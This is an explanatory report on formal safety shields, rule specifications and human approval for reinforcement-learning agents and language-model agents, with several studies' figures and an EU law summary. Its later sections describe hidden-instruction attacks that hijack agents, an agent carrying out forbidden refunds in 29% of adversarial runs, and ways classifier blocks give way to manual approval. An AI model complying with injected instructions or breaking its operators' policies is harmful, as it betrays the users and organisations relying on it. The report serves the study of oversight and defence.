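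An environment model can also exclude something that happens. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. It has two rules:

- G(high water → X pump on)
- G(methane → X pump off), because pumping in methane risks an explosion.

The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rules require the pump to be both on and off one step later, so no action is safe. The original proof doesn't cover this situation, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

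Rules can conflict even when the people who write them know the environment well. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for air, but it loses a life if it surfaces with no diver on board. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) used a rule that allowed it to surface without a diver when its oxygen was very low. Their follow-up, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), dropped that exception and forbade running out of oxygen. A submarine with no diver and almost no oxygen left cannot obey both rules. A shield that plans far enough ahead can avoid this situation, but once it occurs, the specification doesn't determine which rule to break.

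A shield's specification can leave out some harms. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) tests shields for a software agent that works with files, and defines two routes to harm. In one, the agent enters the production directory before it has confirmation and then writes or deletes something there. In the other, it deletes something elsewhere and then sends a message. An agent that read a private file and sent it to a stranger would take neither route, so a shield built on this definition would not be designed to stop it.

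Other norms are hard to write down. A driver who exercises due care slows down when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may follow. An engineer can add a rule about balls, but due care also applies to a wobbling cyclist, an opening car door and situations nobody has thought of. Formal driving rules replace due care with distances and braking rates, which a program can check but which cover only part of the norm.

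*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with a rule that forbids a chatbot to give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the rule would need a very detailed model of them. A ban on advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about borderline cases, so any formal definition of harm would contradict somebody's judgement.

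### What written rules revealed about Atari agents

An incomplete set of rules can still expose failures that an agent's score doesn't show. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and tested some of the best learned agents of the time against them. Every agent broke 24 of the properties. Only four properties held for all the agents, and these were so easy that agents acting at random satisfied them more than half the time.

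In the full version of the study, which counts 43 properties, a program ran each agent from 30 slightly different starting points and labelled every state as safe or unsafe. An agent passed a test only if all 30 runs were safe, which happened in 72 of 301 tests. The labels were based on the number of lives left, changes in the score, or the colours of particular pixels. The pixel labels took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes, so grounding was a problem even in games with very simple graphics.

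Agents broke some rules that were easy to keep. In the game Assault, a player who fires too often overheats the gun and loses a life. Every agent overheated the gun, although holding fire always prevents this. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but none of the algorithms reached a safety score of 50%. A shield made agents safer but raised average scores only slightly, which may explain why training for a high score had not removed the violations.

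Giacobbe and colleagues' results don't measure how dangerous the agents were. The researchers call their choice of properties highly subjective, and one property classifies any failure to bowl a strike as unsafe.

The shield used the game emulator to try out actions a few steps ahead. Looking five steps ahead was enough to prevent all the violations that an agent could avoid by acting differently within the last ten frames, but one of the two agents tested in detail still broke 26 properties in every run. In Bowling, for example, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins. The emulator accepts up to 18 actions per step, so the number of possible sequences can grow from 1.9 million for five steps to 3.6 trillion for ten.

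Goodall and Belardinelli later replaced the emulator with a learned model of the game, which made it practical to use the shield during training. People still had to supply the safety labels. The table shows violations over 10 million training steps, as reported in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

| Game | Main rules | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Reduction |
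|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Do not get hit or overheat | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Double Dunk | Stay in bounds, clear the ball before shooting | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | Do not crash | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| Kung-Fu Master | Do not lose energy or a life | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | Surface only with a diver, do not get hit or run out of oxygen | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

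Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller reductions could be due to chance. In Enduro, an older algorithm with no shield had only 108,000 violations. The learned model made the shield easier to apply, but thousands of violations remained in every game.

Better symbols solve only part of the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on altered versions of Atari games, including some agents that received information about objects instead of raw images. Those agents coped better when a game looked different, but they still relied on shortcuts that failed when the game worked differently.

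### Monitoring and repairing assumptions

A monitoring program can check a shield's assumptions while the system runs. In the mine, it can raise an alarm as soon as high water and methane occur together, but by then the assumption has already failed and the shield may have no safe action left. The monitor also checks only the assumptions that somebody wrote down.

Observation cannot refute some assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues also required that high water always eventually clear, which the pump can't achieve if methane never goes away. So they had to assume that methane always eventually clears for at least two steps. This is a liveness property, so a monitor can only warn that the methane is lasting unusually long.

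Statistical tests can check less visible assumptions. The shields for the file agent rely on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* tests this by checking whether the previous state still helps to predict the next one. If it does, the model's state is missing relevant information.

After detecting a violation, the system of Georgescu and colleagues pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

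1. It weakens the assumptions until they allow what just happened. For the pump, it deletes the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
2. It checks whether any controller could still satisfy all the rules.
3. If none could, it works out how the environment could force a violation and uses this to weaken the rules.
4. It builds a new shield from the result.

This is fast enough to attempt during operation because the specification has a restricted form called GR(1), in which a list of assumptions implies a list of guarantees. The time to compute a controller for a GR(1) specification grows polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas for unrestricted linear temporal logic it can grow doubly exponentially.

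The repaired pump rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Weakening the methane rule instead would also have removed the conflict. Georgescu and colleagues kept that rule because they considered pumping in methane highly dangerous, a judgement about mines that they could not derive from the logic.

The learners trained in a simulated mine where the original assumption held and were then tested where it could fail. Rewards closer to zero are better.

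| Controller | Followed the repaired rules | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learner with the original shield, which lets actions through in a conflict | 0% | −747 |
| Learner with a shield repaired during operation | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |

Two learning methods that had followed the rules in training without a shield succeeded only about 1% of the time under the new conditions.

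The repaired rules allow the water to rise while methane is present, so the 100% success rate doesn't mean that the mine stayed dry. In the simulation, methane lasts four steps on average. At the highest inflow, the water can rise 8 units in that time, from the alarm level of 10 to the maximum of 18. A controller that leaves the pump off throughout would count as fully successful.

The same researchers changed Seaquest so that oxygen ran out twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. The original shield failed in the changed game, while the repaired one always kept the submarine supplied with oxygen. In the repair they describe, the program did this by dropping two rescue goals, and it recorded the change in a log that a person could read.

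Georgescu and colleagues note that their method requires a finite set of discrete states and that repairing large specifications can be slow. The method is also harder to use on moving systems, since a car at speed can't pause to wait for new rules.

### Rules from data and from plain language

Engineers can also try to extract rules from recorded behaviour, a method called specification mining. A program might start with the template G(distance > c) and search for the largest value of c that fits every recording. If the smallest recorded gap between two vehicles is 9 metres, the program will set c just below 9.

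This method copies bad habits as well as good ones. In the German motorway recordings, 37% of vehicles broke the rule on safe following distance, so a rule that fitted all of them would permit tailgating. Engineers could remove the unsafe drivers from the data, but they would first need the definition of a safe distance that they wanted the program to find. Recordings of careful behaviour have the opposite problem. If every recorded trip took place in dry weather, the data can't show whether the drivers avoided rain because it was dangerous or just never encountered any.

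The file-agent study avoids part of this difficulty by learning the model from data while people define the harm. The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of a competent agent that never took either harmful route. A program can estimate from such logs what individual actions do, then calculate whether a sequence of them could lead to harm, even if no recorded agent carried out the whole sequence.

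Another way to make specifications easier to write is to have a language model translate ordinary sentences into temporal logic. The danger is a valid formula with the wrong meaning. Consider the instruction "After a low-battery warning, accept no jobs until you have recharged." A translator could reasonably produce either of these formulas:

- G(warning → (no jobs U recharged))
- G(warning → ((no jobs U recharged) or G(no jobs)))

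A robot that stops accepting jobs and never recharges breaks the first formula but satisfies the second. Software that checks only the grammar would accept both formulas. A user is more likely to notice the difference if the program shows an example of behaviour that one formula allows and the other forbids.

A translator can be accurate on single rules and still produce a faulty specification. If it translates each rule correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every rule in a 20-rule specification right only 36% of the time. Even a perfect translation will omit any harm that the original sentences left out.

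Dalrymple and colleagues rank types of specification from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Specifications written in ordinary language and interpreted by an opaque AI system are at level 2. Those that AI assembles from parts audited by people are at level 5, which suggests that much of a translation's value depends on that audit.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

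Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend formal guarantees to much more capable AI systems. In their "guaranteed safe AI" approach, a world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system complies or calculates an upper limit on the risk. They argue that testing alone is insufficient because it can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release.

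In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that software could rarely get accurate enough data about starting conditions. Engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely. Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs but considers modelling and specification harder. AI has since become much better at proving theorems, but that does not resolve his objection about modelling and specification.

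A co-author of the original proposal replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be safe without being exact. It only has to include everything that could happen, as the water tank's model does. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about people, whose behaviour a model can represent as a set of possibilities instead of a single prediction. They also suggest a way to allow for errors in the model. If the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε per step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least

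(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1%, the formula gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. It is useful only if engineers can justify their value for ε, and an event they never considered could make that value wrong.

A broad model also leaves the system fewer permitted actions, sometimes too few to be useful, as with the car on a busy motorway. One commenter on the reply called the idea of useful models of this kind "risible" and argued that monitoring a system would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. The monitoring argument is weak because the guarantee depends on assumptions that a monitor can check. The doubt about useful models is more serious and can only be settled case by case.

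One disputed case is a machine that makes DNA. The reply proposes letting the machine make a virus's DNA only if none of the proteins the virus encodes could help it enter a human cell, because such a virus could not infect a person. The check would also block some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds considers biological guarantees far beyond current science, since researchers do not yet know what much of human RNA does. Even a perfect check would cover only the harm it defines, so it could approve a virus that causes famine by destroying crops.

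Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally against the claim that the world is too complex to model. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, and they reason that a world predictable enough for such plans must be predictable enough for a good model. This doesn't quite follow, because a plan can succeed if the AI predicts one course of events well enough, while a proof has to cover every course of events the specification concerns. People might also be unable to audit the AI's own model.

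The two sides partly agree on practical uses. The reply concedes that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, but defends it for uses such as power grids, supply chains and critical software. Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software but says it is no substitute for working on AI safety. Dickson accused advocates of promising failure rates of zero, and Agustín Martinez Suñe answered that the approach requires a measurable limit on risk, which need not be zero.

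The UK research agency ARIA is funding work on these ideas with £59 million, in a programme directed by Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA (2025) then announced that the programme would expand its tools for modelling and verification instead of developing specialised AI systems, because general AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes the goal as closing the gap between how fast AI writes software and how well people can verify it. The programme still covers physical systems but now emphasises software, where critics also see a use for proofs.

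### Can a human approver fill the gaps?

A human approver can refuse an action that looks harmful, such as sending a private file to a stranger, even if no rule mentions it. A mine operator faced with both methane and high water can evacuate the mine, an option that the pump's specification doesn't contain.

But people make grounding errors too. The Waymo assistant who answered "No" to a car's query about a school bus with active signals applied the wrong label, just as a faulty detector might. An approver who works from a screen also depends on the software behind it, as in the invoice example. If the display leaves out the fact that makes an action harmful, the approver's broader judgement won't help.

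Approvers have no fixed standard either. One mine operator might run the pump briefly at low methane levels to save the equipment, while another might refuse. The same person may decide differently late in a shift, as the falling refusal rates in Anthropic's test suggest. This flexibility helps with norms such as due care, which no threshold fully captures, but it means nobody can state in advance what the approver will block.

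Dalrymple and colleagues place evaluation by a pool of human judges at level 1 of their scale, just above having no specification. They rank methods by the assurance they could provide, so the low position doesn't show that people are poor at noticing harms that a specification omits.

The approval experiments provide little direct evidence on that question. Hossain and colleagues, Yan and Anthropic all decided which requests were dangerous before counting how many people refused them. They therefore measured how often people catch harms that a researcher had already thought of, many of which a specification could also have listed.

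## Combining formal checks with human decisions

A human approver is most useful when the specification doesn't determine what to do, as when the pump faced high water and methane at the same time. In other cases, software is faster and more consistent. Designers who use both a shield and a human approver have to decide which questions go to the person and which decision prevails when the two conflict.

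### Rules that stop an agent or ask its user

Some rule languages for software agents let designers choose, for each rule, whether to ask a person or respond automatically. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes one in which every rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The agent can then send $100 to the user's son Bob without asking, but must ask before sending it to a new colleague who is also called Bob. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a substitute action, or make the language model re-examine its plan.

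Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent refused many of them but tried to run 422 programs. In two categories, the programs did not contain the intended flaw. In the others, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs (91%). The researchers then acted as the user and inspected the flagged programs, allowing 58 as harmless and stopping 275. They were examining each program carefully for a study, so this is weak evidence about how ordinary users would respond.

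In a test with a robot agent, the rules prevented every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 59% to 54%.

Checking a condition took 1 to 3 milliseconds, but asking the user means waiting for an answer. The coding tasks averaged about 25 seconds, and a single prompt would add 16 to 39 seconds at the median decision times that Hossain and colleagues measured.

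### Rules about the order of steps

Many company policies concern the order of actions, such as identifying a customer before opening their order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. Before each step, a solver (a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true) checks the proposed action against the rules and the history so far. If the action would break a rule, the agent has to generate a different action.

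Agents with Agent-C never broke a rule, but this follows from the design, because the test checked the same rules that the software enforced. The adversarial tests are more informative. In 17 retail scenarios, a simulated customer tried to obtain something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. In the refund case, the agent refused and passed the matter to a human employee.

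Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which is faster because it tracks each rule with an automaton much like the water tank's. They tested it on customer-service tasks that the policy either allowed or forbade. Agents with ContrAgent completed 90% of the permitted tasks, compared with 91% for unguarded agents. When a second language model judged each action instead, it blocked just as many forbidden tasks, but completion of permitted tasks fell to 24%. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

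In a replay of recorded attacks that used hidden instructions to try to hijack an agent, ContrAgent reduced the success rate from 18% to 5.3%. In most of the attacks it missed, the agent took no harmful action that a gate could have blocked. For example, some attacks only changed the agent's written reply.

Blocking can also leave an agent stuck. In ContrAgent's healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent was told why its action had been blocked but did not try again. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a shield that also recommends a next step. As with the water tank, the method solves a game to find the unsafe actions, but it also identifies actions that would make progress on an unfinished duty. If an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the shield blocks the booking and tells the agent to check the distance first.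 It also stops the agent from ending the session before booking the trip. Software can check that a duty is "eventually" completed because the end of the session serves as the deadline.

| System | What the test measured | Without the system | With the system | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec (Wang and colleagues) | Risky programs flagged | not applicable | 91% | 1 to 3 ms per check |
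| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | Retail tasks with no rule broken, using the open model Qwen3-32B | 38% | 100% | 147 s per task |
| ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues) | Forbidden tasks blocked | 32% | 98% | 0.135 s per task |
| MENTOR (Anand and colleagues) | Airline tasks done correctly in all five attempts, using GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 61% | negligible |

These percentages aren't comparable across systems because the tests differ. MENTOR's figure is low partly because an agent had to both finish the task and obey the rules in all five attempts. MENTOR relies on language models to translate the company manual into formulas and to interpret free text while the agent works, and either step can introduce errors.

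### Calling a person when an assumption fails

Each rule in ContrAgent is a contract with two parts. The assumption describes what the environment must provide, and the guarantee describes what the agent must then do. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and require the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit.

If the refund limit is $42 and the agent proposes $50, the agent has broken the guarantee. If the policy service sends invalid data, the assumption has failed, and the limit itself may be wrong. ContrAgent reports which of these happened, so a person can refuse the refund in the first case and investigate the service in the second.

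ContrAgent rejects an event that permanently violates an assumption, whereas the water tank's shield blocked nothing after its model failed. Each contract specifies whether to refuse a blocked action, replace it with a safer one or refer it to a person. The software can also withhold a bad result from the agent, but this doesn't undo anything the tool has already done.

A system can refer a refund decision to a person because a refund can wait, but a moving car needs an automatic fallback, such as stopping, before it contacts a remote assistant.

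### Approving the rules or the plan

People can also approve the rules in advance and leave software to check each action. Xiao and colleagues use a language model to turn a written policy into formulas, then translate the formulas back into ordinary language for a person to review.

That review matters because the first translation may be wrong. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, the rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Rules written by people prevented violations in all eight. In one easily noticed mistake, a guideline about pouring liquids safely became a ban on all pouring, even onto houseplants. A less obvious mistake was in a rule about where to put a lit candle, which didn't check whether the robot was holding one.

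Anand and colleagues use examples to look for such errors. One language model translates the manual into formulas, while another writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. Any disagreement between the formulas and the labels triggers a revision. Agreement is some evidence that the translation is right, but both models could misread the manual in the same way. A person who knows the manual could check the sample runs without reading any formulas.

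Approving rules in advance saves effort only if the rules settle most cases. In Yan's experiment, people mostly chose "ask", which meant they would still have to decide when prompted. Rules can also be too broad. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules, such as one allowing any Python program, permitted practically anything.

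Users can instead approve a plan while software checks the steps. The software then needs a definition of which steps the plan covers, because permission to "clean up the project" could cover almost any deletion. Agent-C records a user's confirmation as a step in the history, so a formal rule can require it before a particular action. This ensures that the confirmation is on record, but not that the user read the request.

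### Asking for help within a budget

A policy can also trigger human intervention itself. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) describes a method for imitation learning in which a robot requests help when a situation is unlike its training data or when its estimated chance of completing the task is low. The supervisor sets how often people should intervene, and the method adjusts its thresholds for requesting help to match.

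Suppose a robot makes 10,000 decisions in a shift, 20 of them dangerous, and can ask a person to review 100. If its scores place 15 of the dangerous decisions among the top 100, about one in seven of the decisions the person reviews is dangerous, compared with one in 500 overall. This should help, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. If the person catches 90% of those 15, the arrangement stops 13 or 14 of the 20 dangerous decisions, while the five outside the top 100 go ahead without review.

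A budget can also fail when conditions get worse. If 200 decisions are dangerous and the robot raises its threshold to stay within 100 requests, at least 100 of those decisions never reach a person. A fixed threshold would let requests rise with the danger but might overwhelm the supervisor. A formal shield could cover the decisions nobody reviews, at least for the dangers listed in its specification.

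### Withdrawing approval in stages

Some organisations begin with human approval of every action and reduce it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and this limit stays fixed as human review decreases.

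Physicians can block a prescription only in the first stage, which covers the first 100 patients. For later patients, they can correct a mistake after the system has issued the prescription.

The number of cases reviewed limits what each stage can establish. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without one, the upper limit is 0.6%. Both figures assume that physicians notice every error. Physicians will find rare errors slowly through weekly samples. If they check 5% of prescriptions and one in 200 contains an error, they will see one erroneous prescription for every 4,000 issued, on average.

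Utah's earlier pilot involves greater medical risk. An AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. Physicians review its decisions in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in about 6.5% of all cases, the system would have renewed a prescription against the physician's judgement. Some of these disagreements may have been reasonable differences of opinion, but physicians who expect the system to be right may also agree too readily. The sample was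 small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has started an independent review.

### What two layers miss together

If two gates check the same action and either can block it, a dangerous action gets through only when both miss it. The probability is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Multiplying the two gates' overall miss rates gives the rate at which both miss only if their errors are independent. Independence can be tested with data from Anthropic's planted-command study, because the learned classifier and the human testers judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

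| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands. People caught 6 of those, so human review lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. People approved 86.4% of the commands overall, so if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, about 100 commands would have passed both checks instead of 110.

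People caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. Chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one study in a hundred. The gap probably arose because some commands looked harmless to both the people and the classifier.

The testers and the classifier worked separately. If people reviewed only the commands the classifier had passed, dangerous ones would be rarer and people might trust the classifier, so they could catch even fewer of them. These figures are also for people paired with a learned classifier, and the joint miss rate for people and a formal shield is unknown. People might add more to a shield than to a classifier, because a shield misses everything outside its specification, but they would add little if they and the shield relied on the same faulty label.

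### When the person and the software disagree

The study's figures can also show how much depends on who has the final say.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands carried out, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The person decides alone | 910 |
| The classifier decides alone | 116 |
| Both must allow the command | 110 |
| The classifier decides, but the person can lift a block | 916 |

The last row assumes that people would respond to a blocked command as they did to an ordinary prompt. A warning would probably make them more careful, so 916 is likely too high. But an easy override could still remove most of the classifier's benefit.

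The case for letting software overrule a person is strongest when that person has little time, is tired or might be the source of the danger. For example, a rule against sending refunds to a different account exists to stop the customer who demands one. If anyone may grant an exception, it should be an authorized employee.

The argument for letting a person overrule a shield is that the shield may be enforcing the wrong rule or relying on a failed model. A shield that prevents a car from crossing a solid line, for example, could leave it stuck behind a broken-down lorry. A person can see that the rule does not fit the situation, and anyone an organisation holds responsible for the outcome needs the power to change it. F-16 pilots insisted on an override for similar reasons.

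Letting either the shield or the human approver stop an action, but neither force one, would avoid many accidents, provided that stopping is safe. Stopping a car in a traffic lane or a pump in a flooding mine isn't always safe, so such systems need a fallback that designers have checked in advance.

Designers can also decide for each rule whether the formal check or the human takes precedence. In AgentSpec, a rule that stops the agent is final, while one that asks the user leaves the decision to them. In Claude Code's automatic mode, users can't click to approve sending secrets outside the company. They have to leave the mode or run the command themselves, so they keep ultimate control but can't allow the action through a careless approval.

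The same product returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This prevents the agent from getting stuck, but it also replaces the classifier with human approval, which the planted-command study suggests is the weaker check, just after the classifier has blocked several actions. The blocks may alert the user to a problem, but a more cautious design would still keep the classifier's strictest rules in force during manual approval.

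### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
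- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article does not generally require a person to approve every action, so supervision with a stop button could be enough for some systems. The stop button may depend on software, because a humanoid robot or a moving car needs a controlled manoeuvre to reach a safe state.

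The article doesn't specify whether a person can overrule a shield that blocks their command. The right to override an AI system's output could support letting them do so. But a shield that restricts a person's own command is a different case, and the duty to reduce risks to health and safety could support keeping the block.

A stricter rule for identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Both would confirm 4% of false matches if their errors were independent, but up to 20% if they made the same mistakes. Separate checks prevent one reviewer from copying the other, but a poor photograph could still mislead both. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU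 or national law considers it disproportionate.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as machinery.
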